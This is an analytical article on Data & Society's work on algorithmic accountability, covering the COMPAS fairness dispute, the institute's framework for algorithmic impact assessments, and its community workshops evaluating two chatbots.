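# Data &amp; Society's reports on algorithmic accountability and impact assessment

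## What problem did the 2018 primer set out?

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute that began in New York City. It studies the social and political effects of data-driven technology, automation and AI, and aims to shape policy through its research, according to its *About Us* page. The technology scholar danah boyd (who writes the name in lower case) founded the institute and sat on its board from 2013 to 2023, according to its profile of boyd. In October, the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank, announced a joint residency with Data & Society on how public policy should shape investment in generative AI.

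Data & Society's short 2018 primer set out the problem that software was helping to decide who got a job, a loan or release from jail, but nobody in particular had to answer for the harm it did. The institute's reports on accountability concern algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or informs decisions about people, together with the organisation and procedures that use it. An audit checks such a system against a benchmark. An algorithmic impact assessment documents a system, evaluates its likely effects and assigns responsibility for them. The problem the primer described also underlies the institute's long 2021 report on impact assessments.

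### From a workshop to Congress

Data & Society had already used the primer's title in March 2014, for a discussion paper at a New York workshop on "big data" that it ran with a grant from the Sloan Foundation. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd (2014) treated accountability as a matter of "checks and balances to power" and wrote largely in questions. They asked whether police in Philadelphia and Baltimore undermined due process by using software to predict which parolees might commit murder. They also asked who would notice discrimination when an insurer's algorithm could infer race without recording it, and whether blaming "the algorithm" let institutions avoid responsibility for their own practices. Reporters had exposed the racial pattern in New York's stop-and-frisk policing because they had access to the data, but it was unclear what they could do when the evidence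 was inside a piece of software.

In spring 2017, researchers from across Data & Society formed a working group on algorithmic accountability. Each member had to write a two-page case study from a field such as health, labour, education or child protection. Caplan, Donovan and colleagues (2018) drew on the group's discussions to write *Algorithmic Accountability*, a primer for a briefing of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning members of the US Congress. Data & Society published it on 18 April 2018.

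### Responsibility, redress and six complications

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability* diagnoses many problems that had only been raised as questions in 2014. In the primer, algorithmic accountability means deciding who is responsible when automated decisions cause discriminatory or unequal harm. Caplan and colleagues add that an accountable system must include "a mechanism for redress". Without one, a company could accept responsibility and still leave the people it had harmed no better off.

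The primer describes six complications. Bias is the most familiar. Designers build their own values into a system, and a system that learns from past decisions copies the prejudice in them. Opacity makes the bias hard to find. Drawing on the scholar Jenna Burrell, the primer attributes opacity to deliberate secrecy, auditors' lack of training and the complexity of the systems. It grants that openness has risks too, since people who knew a little about how Twitter chose its trending topics could manipulate them. Another complication is repurposing. Building an algorithm from scratch is expensive, so firms reuse old ones in settings they weren't designed for. PredPol, a predictive-policing company, took a method for forecasting earthquakes and used it to send police to crime hotspots, although arrest records, unlike earthquake records, are racially biased.

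The other complications are more institutional. Independent auditors had looked for discrimination in finance since the 1970s, but auditors of algorithms had no agreed standard for judging social effects. Whoever decides which data are relevant holds power, and data brokers can combine harmless-looking details into a substitute for a legally protected characteristic. Trust complicates liability, because when software advises an expert, it becomes unclear who made the decision. The result may be what Caplan and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", where one party is legally liable for a system it does not fully control. Their example is the airline pilot, who answers for the behaviour of a largely computerised plane.

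The primer calls the resulting harm "technological redlining", a term that the communication scholar Safiya Noble defined for the publication. Redlining was American lenders' practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. In the digital form, algorithms sort people by their data profiles and shut Black, Latino and Native American people out of housing, education and other goods, often without their knowledge. Congress has outlawed the older practice, but Noble argues that the digital form is harder to identify because it operates through online platforms and software.

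Because there was no official auditor, journalists had taken on the work. They could give a closed system different inputs and compare the outputs, or collaborate with academics and whistleblowers. But journalists cannot order a company to change its product, so Caplan and colleagues want enforceable policies, starting with standard assessments of potential harm and audits before and after a product goes on the market. They do not specify who should run the tests or what result should keep a product off the market.

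### The COMPAS dispute

The primer's main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prison services. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the scores drew on 137 questions, none of them about race, and that Northpointe kept its calculations secret.

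The reporters could still test the scores because Florida's strong open-records laws required the Broward County sheriff to release them. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the team matched the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

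| Outcome after two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (higher scores among those who did not reoffend) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (low scores among those who reoffended) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
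| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A Black defendant who did not reoffend was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row and replied that a higher score meant much the same thing for both groups, and that the unequal errors were a natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different scores. It also said the error figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

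Caplan and colleagues report this exchange fairly, but they introduce it with the claim that a "newly-created algorithmic system has imposed stricter jail sentences on black defendants". That overstates the evidence. The error rates come from Broward County, which used the scores to decide on release before trial, not for sentencing. Wisconsin judges did cite the scores at sentencing. Angwin and colleagues describe one who threw out a plea deal for Paul Zilly, convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and gave him two years in prison after seeing his scores. The judge later cut the term to 18 months and said this would probably have been the sentence without COMPAS. So a score can lengthen a sentence, but ProPublica's figures do not measure how often that happens, or to whom. The wording also shifts responsibility from the judges, who impose the sentences, to the software, although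 Caplan and colleagues insist elsewhere that "algorithms do not make mistakes, humans do".

### What a public standard could settle

Caplan and colleagues trace the dispute to the lack of a standard definition of algorithmic bias, which left Northpointe free to create its own definition of fairness, and to the lack of a mechanism for holding anyone to account.

The point about definitions is only partly right, because Northpointe did not invent its measure. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traces it to educational and psychological testing, where it is a widely accepted criterion of fairness. But there had been no public decision about whether that criterion should apply in court. Chouldechova's main result implies that no such decision could have satisfied both sides.

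Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who go on to reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high. These four quantities always obey the equation

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

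For example, suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people reoffend, and that the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. It correctly rates 65% of the 500 reoffenders, or 325 people, as high risk. They must be 60% of everyone with a high rating, so about 542 people have one, and about 217 of them will not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 217 out of 500, or 43%. In a second group of 1,000, only 400 people reoffend, but the PPV and FNR are the same. The score rates 260 reoffenders as high risk, so about 433 people have a high rating, and about 173 of them will not reoffend. The false positive rate is now 173 out of 600, or 29%.

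The score is equally good at its job in both groups by two of the three measures, and the third comes out half again as high in the first group. In ProPublica's data 51% of Black defendants reoffended and 39% of white defendants did, so some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable. (The real gap in false positives was wider than in this example because the false negative rates differed as well.)

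Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% would make the two groups' rates equal, but with the PPV still at 0.6, the score would then miss about 57% of that group's reoffenders, against 35% in the second group. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, a legislature cannot require equality on every measure at once, though it can choose which measure should count.

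That choice still matters. Chouldechova argues that balancing the error rates may be preferable where a high score brings a harsher penalty, because unequal errors then lead directly to unequal punishment. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the scores no longer met Northpointe's criterion. The same article, from December 2016, reported that four groups of researchers had independently found the conflict between the two criteria. Over a year later, Caplan and colleagues cite Chouldechova's paper for a definition of fairness but leave out the trade-off, which makes a public standard look like a more complete remedy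 than it could be.

The data also have problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that started the argument remains. A harder problem is that *p* is based on arrests, not crimes. Caplan and colleagues note that police have historically arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people. If policing explains part of the gap between 51% and 39%, a score could satisfy Northpointe's criterion exactly and still pass police bias on to the courts, and none of the measures in the equation would show it.

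The complaint about enforcement is better supported. Northpointe declined to comment on the new research, and ProPublica found that Broward officials had changed nothing about how they used the scores. Some legal challenge was possible, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court reviewed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. An article in the Washington Post (2016) noted that the court upheld the practice in a ruling that cited the controversy. But no public body had the job of choosing a fairness measure and making vendors and courts meet it.

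### A rival proposal

A month after the primer appeared, New and Castro (2018), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for much lighter regulation in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*. They would hold the operator (the company or agency that deploys an algorithm) liable, not the developer. If an operator broke an existing law and caused significant harm, a regulator would check whether it had controls to verify that the algorithm worked as intended, and whether it could identify and correct harmful outcomes. An operator that failed either test would face a heavier penalty. An operator that had acted responsibly might face no penalty if the algorithm's benefits outweighed the harm.

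New and Castro reject both general mandates for all algorithms and a new regulator to oversee them, because harm in lending differs from harm in medicine and existing agencies already know their sectors. They expect market pressure to prevent much of the harm, since a bank that misjudges its borrowers loses money.

New and Castro acknowledge that this expectation is weakest in cases like COMPAS, because wrongly refusing parole harms the prisoner far more than the court system. They would therefore accept a requirement that algorithms used in judicial decisions be open-source, and compulsory impact assessments where public agencies make decisions with serious consequences. The two sides are closer on government use than their rhetoric suggests.

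New and Castro still disagree with Caplan and colleagues about who should be held accountable. Broward County paid about $22,000 a year for software whose calculations the vendor would not disclose, and making the county alone liable could turn it into the crumple zone that Caplan and colleagues describe. New and Castro would reply that liable operators will demand better products and developers will have to supply them. That may be true of a large bank but seems less likely for a sheriff's office. New and Castro's test of whether an algorithm works as intended would also have missed the problem, because Northpointe said it had designed COMPAS to be equally accurate for both groups, and it roughly was by that measure.

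New and Castro also admit that an algorithm can disadvantage a racial group through a proxy such as a zip code without the public, the regulator or even the operator noticing. Enforcement that waits for a violation depends on somebody noticing. Audits before and after a system goes on the market would check for such harm, which is probably the best argument for the primer's approach. That argument doesn't answer the objection about cost. Caplan and colleagues distinguish song recommendations from "big decisions about people's lives" and want governance to fit its context, but they offer no rule for deciding which systems are important enough to test.

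## When does an impact assessment hold anyone to account?

Caplan and colleagues wanted standard assessments of potential harm, but they did not specify who should run them or what should happen after a bad result. In June 2021, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf took up those questions in Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*. The same five researchers had presented the underlying theory at a computing conference three months earlier, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021).

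Impact assessments appeal partly because legislators don't need to understand the software themselves. In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (2021), Moss, Singh and colleagues ask why anyone should expect legislators to become experts. A law can instead require the people who understand a system to describe it, and can make someone responsible for its effects. In their view, whether this works depends on who receives the description and what that body can do about it.

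### Five older kinds of assessment

Governments and companies assessed impacts for decades before anyone applied the idea to algorithms. Moss and colleagues compared five kinds of assessment, using laws, regulations, finished assessments and histories of each field. They chose these five kinds because they deal with problems like those algorithms raise, and because the institutions already using them would probably take part in algorithmic assessments too.

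| Assessment | Who answers | To whom | What assessors measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | City officials who approve a development | Voters | Effects on the city's budget |
| Environmental | A developer, such as an energy company | The agency that issues the permit | Changes to water, soil, wildlife and other resources |
| Human rights | A company | Usually itself | Effects on rights such as security and privacy |
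| Data protection (EU) | An organisation that holds personal data | A national data protection authority | Risks to people's rights and freedoms |
| Privacy (US) | A government agency | No separate body, only the public and possible fines | What a privacy failure would cost the agency |

The comparison covers how each process is supposed to work. It does not measure how much harm each one prevented, so it supports an argument about design but not a ranking by results. Who counts as the actor and who counts as the forum also depends on the decision in question. In the researchers' fiscal example, a 2016 development in Menlo Park, a developer answers to the city council. In their general description, the council answers to voters, which is also true of the Menlo Park project.

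### How a harm becomes an impact

In all five processes, an impact is a measure that somebody has to define. Menlo Park's consultants turned worries about schools, street safety and jobs into a single figure for the city's budget. An environmental assessor estimates how much pollution a river will contain with and without a project, but the harm is illness, or crops that nobody can eat. Connecting the measure to the harm takes a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. Metcalf and colleagues describe impacts as "constructed", meaning that people have to agree on a way to measure an effect before an institution can act on it, not that impacts are unreal.

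Moss and colleagues give unequal error rates in an algorithmic hiring tool as an example of an impact, and unfair exclusion from the job as the harm. The measured impact can shrink while the harm grows. Suppose a tool screens 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, and wrongly rejects 30 of the women and 10 of the men. The disparity is 20 percentage points, and the tool excludes 40 qualified people. If the vendor adjusts the tool so that it wrongly rejects 30 men as well, the disparity falls to zero, but the tool now excludes 60 qualified people and the women are no better off. Cutting the women's wrongful rejections to 10 would also remove the disparity, with only 20 people excluded.

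The disparity is still worth measuring, because unequal treatment is a harm in itself and a simple count of rejections would miss it. But if an assessor reports only the disparity, the vendor can satisfy the assessor with the worse repair. Metcalf and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

Both repairs work only if the harm comes from error. But a system can also do harm while working exactly as its designers intended, which Moss and colleagues call the "specification dilemma". Face recognition has led police to arrest the wrong people, and better accuracy would make that rarer. It would not help someone who stays away from a protest because the police might recognise them, and it would make it easier for a stalker to identify a stranger. Northpointe defended COMPAS by saying that its scores were equally accurate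 for both groups, which left open whether the scores could do harm even when accurate.

### Who answers to whom

Moss and colleagues take their definition of accountability from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Metcalf and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the forum must be able to order changes to the system or provide a remedy for harm. The difference matters when a company argues that public opinion already holds it to account. A boycott is a consequence, so it might satisfy Bovens's wording, but boycotters cannot order a redesign.

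Impacts and accountability also depend on each other, which the researchers call "co-construction". People have little reason to measure an effect until someone has to answer for it, and without an agreed measure it is unclear what that person is answering for. Privacy assessments, in the table above, are an example. An American agency largely judges its own, and the impacts it considers include fines, cancelled projects and lost public trust, all of which harm the agency itself. In environmental assessment, by contrast, legislation, lawsuits and scholarship have extended the list of impacts since the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970. The list now includes archaeological sites, traffic and which communities have borne the pollution in the past. Outside agencies and people who could sue probably had more reason than developers to ask for a longer list.

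This dependence makes it hard to know when an assessment is complete. An assessment is adequate if it finds the harms that matter, but assessors discover those harms by carrying out the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress". More evidence can narrow the gap between impacts and harms but cannot prove that nothing is missing, so someone needs the authority to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

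Metcalf and colleagues do not trust any one party to decide alone what an impact assessment should cover. Regulators lack close contact with the affected communities, and independent investigators rarely have access to a system's design. The company has that access, but also a motive to define the task narrowly. Metcalf and colleagues call the danger "legal endogeneity", a sociolegal term they take from Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh. It describes what happens when a law leaves companies to work out what compliance means and their answer becomes the standard.

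A voluntary self-assessment, however careful, does not hold a company to account, because the company that built the system also decides whether its own explanation is good enough. This makes it both the actor and the forum. Most human rights assessments fail for this reason, even when a company hires outside consultants to write them. Moss and colleagues still accept that voluntary audits have real effects, and they expect companies' internal testing to supply much of the material for any formal assessment.

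### The ten components

Moss and colleagues derive ten "constitutive components" from the five older processes. Each is easiest to understand as a question that has an answer for every process, even if that answer is "nobody" or "never". Moss and colleagues describe several failure modes for most components, and the table gives one for each.

| Component | Question | One failure mode |
|---|---|---|
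| Source of legitimacy | What law or norm gives the process authority? | The law is so vague that industry regulates itself |
| Actor and forum | Who answers to whom? | The actor is its own forum |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment? | Broad exemptions let developers avoid it |
| Time frame | When does it take place? | Assessors look once, and the system later changes |
| Public access | Who can see the evidence? | Secrecy prevents people from protecting their interests |
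| Public consultation | Who can contribute? | Officials hold a consultation that changes nothing |
| Method | How do assessors gather evidence? | A checklist misses effects in the real world |
| Assessors | Who does the work? | They need the industry's goodwill to get more work |
| Impacts | What do they measure? | A common measure leaves out harms that do not fit it |
| Harms and redress | What harm do people suffer, and how can they get a remedy? | People cannot report a harm that the assessors missed |

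The list is useful for finding gaps but less helpful for judging how serious they are. Moss and colleagues do not rank the components or explain whether a powerful forum could make up for a weak consultation. They write that an assessment achieves real accountability only when it addresses the failure modes of every component. Environmental assessment, probably the strongest of the five models, doesn't meet that standard. Moss and colleagues cite research on environmental racism which found that some assessments ignored the communities closest to a dangerous facility and did not properly consider other sites.

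### Gas wells in Wyoming and Facebook in Myanmar

Two of the report's cases show what a separate forum adds. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in northeastern Wyoming. It needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, so it hired consultants to assess the site. They recorded the condition of the air, soil and water and looked for vulnerable species and historic remains. They graded the likely impacts by severity and compared the plan with a smaller project and with no drilling. The bureau published the results, invited public comments and issued the permit.

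Moss and colleagues present this as a full environmental impact statement, but the document they cite is an "environmental assessment", a shorter form of review under the same law. They also don't report that the bureau changed anything in Anadarko's plan. The case is therefore an example of a forum that had the power to refuse a permit but did not use it. That power still gave Anadarko a reason to answer the bureau's questions, because the company could not drill without a permit.

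Facebook was under no such pressure from a regulator in 2018, when it commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess its role in Myanmar. Around 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused the company of letting hate speech spread on its platform. BSR visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 people there, as well as Facebook employees. It found effects on security, privacy, freedom of expression and other rights, including the risk that Facebook would fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. But Moss and colleagues point out that the word "refugee" never appeared in the assessment. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it mentioned genocide twice, once in connection with Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once with help the company could offer victims.

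Facebook published the assessment, which was unusual, and Metcalf and colleagues give it part of the credit for the company's removal of accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's. But Facebook chose which recommendations to follow, and nobody could require it to compensate the people who had fled.

The cases differ in more than the forum, so the contrast illustrates the theory but doesn't prove it. Anadarko's consultants studied a project that did not exist yet, while BSR studied violence that had already happened. A related paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, points out that timing affects which impacts assessors can see. Before a launch they rely on tests and earlier uses, and afterwards they can investigate causes. BSR also took its vocabulary from the UN's principles on business and human rights. A regulator using those principles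 might have accepted the same wording, though it could at least have sent the document back with a question about the refugees.

### Three reviews of one screening tool

In 2015 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked for software to help intake staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A team led by the researchers Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein won the contract and built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It combines records from the police, schools and social services, sometimes covering several generations of a family. From these it calculates a score that estimates how likely a child with a similar history is to face a major abuse investigation or enter foster care within a year.

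Moss and colleagues compare three reviews of the tool. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and her co-authors tested it for measurable bias and showed how to recalibrate it. They favoured making it similarly accurate across groups. Vaithianathan was one of the co-authors, so this review was not independent. The ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill asked whether the tool was likely to lead to better outcomes than the alternatives, including doing without it. They assumed that families would experience the county's interventions mainly as support. Virginia Eubanks, who studied struggling families for her book *Automating Inequality*, found that some avoided voluntary help because every contact with the county created a record that could count against them.

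In a passage that Metcalf and colleagues quote, Eubanks also argued that the model's definition of maltreatment was its largest source of racial bias. The score uses past responses by callers, screeners and judges to predict how they will respond, rather than whether a child will be hurt.

Moss and colleagues write that a reader of all three accounts might think "they are describing different systems". They call the county's process exemplary and do not blame the county. They conclude that no final measure of impact exists, and that judging impact takes "a judicious cobbling together of contested evidence" under a forum with real authority and broad consensus behind it.

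Some of the conflict before such a forum would be only apparent. A score can predict foster placements equally well for Black and white children even if the placements themselves are biased, just as a COMPAS score could predict arrests accurately and still reproduce biased policing. Chouldechova's finding and Eubanks's criticism can both be right, and a forum would have to decide which matters more for the use of the tool. But Dare and Gambrill disagree with Eubanks about a fact, and a forum could order a study of whether families avoid help, and how many do.

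No study can determine how many needless investigations a county should accept to find one more abused child. A forum can decide, but the losing side will still think the decision was wrong, so the remedy only moves the conflict. That still has some value, because families would know who made the decision and could challenge it. With three reviews and no forum, the county can pick whichever review it likes.

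The emphasis on consensus is harder to defend. If everyone has to agree, the agency or the vendor can block any finding it dislikes. Without that requirement, the forum is ruling on its own authority, and Metcalf and colleagues insist that a regulator cannot simply decree which impacts count. The history of environmental assessment suggests that rulings can work better than the researchers acknowledge. They write in the June report that litigation partly defined an adequate assessment over the years, and people go to court because they have failed to agree.

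### Should there be a standard design?

Data & Society does not recommend a particular arrangement of the ten components. Moss and colleagues argue that no single model would work for every case because the governing bodies, systems and affected communities vary too much. They also want those communities to help shape the process, which would be difficult if researchers had already designed it. The argument is persuasive about methods, because assessing a medical system requires different evidence from assessing a hiring tool.

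Moss and colleagues are less persuasive about the forum. They leave open whether a government agency should be able to order changes to a private company's system or whether third-party certification would be enough. By their own theory, it would not be enough if the certifier had no power over the company. They could have recommended a minimum, such as a separate forum with the power to order changes and a route to redress, and left the rest to each field. Leaving the question open risks two of the failure modes they list, vague laws and self-defined compliance. They also don't say which systems need an assessment. They suggest looking at a system's purpose, operator, funding and data but set no threshold, so the gap in the 2018 primer remains.

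### What companies do with the duty

Even a well-designed law would rely on companies to carry it out. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst examines how they are likely to respond to one. Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, is a former colleague of Moss, Metcalf and Elish and broadly sympathetic to their project. He identifies two goals for a law that requires impact assessments. One is to make developers think about social effects early enough to change the design. The other is to create a record of their decisions that regulators and the public can learn from.

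Selbst expects the first goal to be hard to achieve. Only the developers have the necessary information and expertise, so they will always have some discretion over what to examine and how thoroughly. Companies that want to avoid liability and protect their profits can use that discretion to complete the paperwork without changing the product. Selbst thinks better design will follow only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". Punishing companies that file no assessment would not solve the problem, because it would not improve the assessments that other companies file.

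Selbst argues that the second goal is more realistic because it does not require full compliance. If many companies explain their choices, regulators can compare them, and when a problem appears later they can look for the decisions that led to it. This only works if the questions are open-ended. A regulator would learn very little from an employer's statement that its hiring tool used personal data, and more from an explanation of where the data came from, why the developers chose it and what effects they expected. To show what a fixed list of questions can miss, Selbst cites a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, in which an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency.

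This is a lower standard than the one Moss and colleagues set. An assessment could fail to hold a company to account for its current system and still help a legislature write a better law. Selbst calls the approach second-best and accepts that some uses, such as face recognition, may call for stronger rules immediately. He also concedes that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, in which case a stopgap could be a mistake.

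A weakness in Selbst's case for partial compliance is that companies have most reason to leave out the decisions that could later embarrass them, which are the ones regulators most need to see. Partial compliance would be enough if the omissions were more or less random. Making every assessment public could make the problem worse, because Selbst expects companies to write more vaguely if competitors and critics can read the result. He is therefore open to confidential assessments that regulators would summarise for the public. That would require a good deal of trust in the regulator, and he acknowledges that secrecy makes it easier for an industry to capture the body that oversees it. He also discusses penalties that escalate when a company refuses to cooperate, and lighter requirements for designs that regulators have already accepted. Both would need an authority with real power over the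 company, so in practice his approach also depends on something like the forum that Moss and colleagues describe.

Both accounts recommend involving affected communities, but Selbst is more pessimistic about it and found no proposal with a workable plan for doing so. A single round of public comments allows no back-and-forth, and community groups often lack the money and the technical and legal expertise to take part. Companies have the technical expertise, but they are not practised at identifying the people a product will hurt or at consulting them.

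## What happened when the lab tried assessments with affected people?

In 2021 Selbst could find no workable plan for involving affected communities in impact assessments. Data & Society opened the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab on 10 May 2023 to develop one by trial and error. State and federal bills would have required technology companies to assess their systems, but Jacob Metcalf told Semafor that nobody knew how. He feared that without tested methods, the companies would "grade their own homework".

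Data & Society (2023) launched the lab with a promise to show that it was possible to measure what automated decisions do to people's lives, and how to do so in the public interest. The Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment helped pay for the work. In the launch statement, Data & Society also warned that an assessment does not prevent harm by itself, and can only document possible consequences as a starting point for debate.

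### From measurement to engagement

Eight months later the lab was less sure that it could measure impacts. Data & Society (2024) observed that companies and policymakers wanted a simple checklist, but a checklist might not capture what people go through. The researchers also worried about "rubber stamping" harmful systems. They had in mind an environmental impact statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline from around 1970. It covered wildlife and ecology but did not fully examine the effects on Inuit life, and it became a justification for building the pipeline.

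By September 2024 the lab's researchers had come to think of their work as "impact engagement" rather than "impact assessment". Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains why. Almost every pilot took far longer than planned, partly because the researchers had to win the trust of both the staff running a system and the people it would affect. Residents of one city wanted to learn about AI, not just evaluate a system for the city. One product changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop, and elsewhere the lab's contacts lost their jobs.

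The change of name also reflected a more limited aim than the one promised at launch. The process collects questions and concerns before a system is released. Data & Society's *Start Here*, the introductory guide in the toolkit that came out of the pilots, acknowledges that the process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system".

An example in Data & Society's *Outreach Plan*, another part of the toolkit, shows a drawback of this approach. A health insurance algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate their medical need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Data & Society argues that patients' groups would probably have asked the right questions before launch, whereas data analysis mostly comes after a system has affected people. But researchers found this bias by comparing patients' health with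 their costs. A discussion group might have suspected the bias but could not have measured it. The insurer could probably have made the same comparison before launch, using old records.

### How a community-based assessment works

Staff at a city agency, nonprofit or company start by choosing one system. Data & Society recommends thorough public engagement for any system that could affect whether people get or keep housing, work or healthcare. This recommendation comes closer to a threshold than anything in the 2018 or 2021 reports, but it would not cover COMPAS or Allegheny County's child-welfare tool.

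Staff then work out whom the system is most likely to hurt. They list the groups that have little say in the organisation's technology decisions, and check earlier research for signs that this type of software works worse for some people. Computer vision, for example, has been less accurate for Black people and worse at detecting people in wheelchairs. They choose at least three of these groups and look for local organisations that represent them. The ideal partner has direct contact with its community, full-time staff and some experience of advocacy.

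Each partner organisation gets two 90-minute sessions, the first on the basics of AI. Data & Society's timetable for the second, *Session 2 Run of Show*, gives city staff five to seven minutes to describe the system. A facilitator then spends ten minutes on first reactions and 15 each on hopes, concerns and what people expect about the data, such as who can see them and for how long. The *Outreach Plan* describes the purpose as seeking input on "whether and how" to use the system, but the timetable includes no direct question about whether to use it, so someone who opposes the whole project has to raise that as a concern.

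Participants receive gift cards and the partner organisation receives an honorarium, both of unspecified value. The host should also arrange interpreters, food and childcare. Afterwards staff analyse the discussions, take the results back to the groups for comment and fill in a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing. The main concerns are then supposed to become priorities for measurement, which somebody else has to carry out. The host also decides how to respond, so it is still its own forum by the standard of the 2021 report.

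In May 2026 Data & Society released a new version, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, with the GovAI Coalition, through which San José shares its work on AI with other cities. The toolkit keeps the two sessions and adds a template for analysing them and a shorter report form. It also changes the tone. The 2024 guide told staff to connect with "vulnerable residents", while the new one uses "your constituents", although it still directs staff to the people a system is most likely to affect. The 2024 guide also required staff to ask themselves at the end of a pilot whether they had proof that full deployment was worth it. The 2026 guide drops that question and notes only that assessment plays a key role in evaluating a pilot. Agencies will probably find the new version easier to adopt, but it gives them less reason to stop short of full deployment.

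### Two chatbots

The lab tried its approach on two chatbots whose makers had very different motives. The first, Zuzi, belonged to Kwanele: Bringing Women Justice, a South African nonprofit since renamed Gender Rights in Tech. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025), Kwanele helped survivors of gender-based violence one to one over WhatsApp but could not meet demand, especially after hours. So it built Zuzi, which used an adapted version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions about protection orders, legal help and prosecution. The lab assessed Zuzi between November 2023 and February 2024 with Bobi Rakova of the Mozilla Foundation. According to a Mozilla Foundation blog post, Mozilla was also helping Kwanele build the chatbot, so it was not a detached observer.

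The 27 participants included six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, and two members of the police. In the first of two workshops, they wrote scenarios about "T", a fictional character who experiences violence and turns to Zuzi. They worked out what T might ask, how the chatbot should reply, and what could go wrong if it replied differently. In the second, they invented their own characters and tried prompts on the chatbot. Fictional characters let participants use what they knew without having to tell their own stories.

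Some of the faults they found were technical. Zuzi repeated itself, struggled with local slang, and told users not to share personal details, then asked for their location. Other problems were noticeable mainly to people who knew how survivors live. An abuser might monitor the phone or notice that the survivor was using it more. Participants found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because many survivors have no such person or depend on the abuser for money. One participant felt the chatbot's questions resembled a police interrogation. Others liked its tone, and one of them compared it to "an older sister with legal knowledge".

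Kwanele mainly wanted feedback that its developers could use to improve the model. It promised to update Zuzi's definitions of abuse and consent and to review how Zuzi handled local services. It also discussed making location details optional, but it made no formal changes during the assessment. Some participants doubted whether AI was the right tool, and the lab concluded that the developers may not have been prepared for such questions. Zuzi now features in Kwanele's app, according to the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*.

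The other chatbot, Zenith, offered tarot readings, astrology, relationship advice and help with stress. It came from a company, owned by a private equity firm, that connects customers with psychics and life coaches. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes two online workshops with 28 undergraduates, most of them in media studies, at a private university in San Francisco. In the first workshop, the students suggested prompts while a facilitator shared the screen. In the second, they tested Zenith's personas in small groups or alone.

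The students worried that users would become dependent on Zenith, that the company might sell their conversations and that the chatbot would respond badly to someone in crisis. The students were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, which makes the privacy concern more serious. The lab did not consult the company's human psychics, who might lose work to the chatbot.

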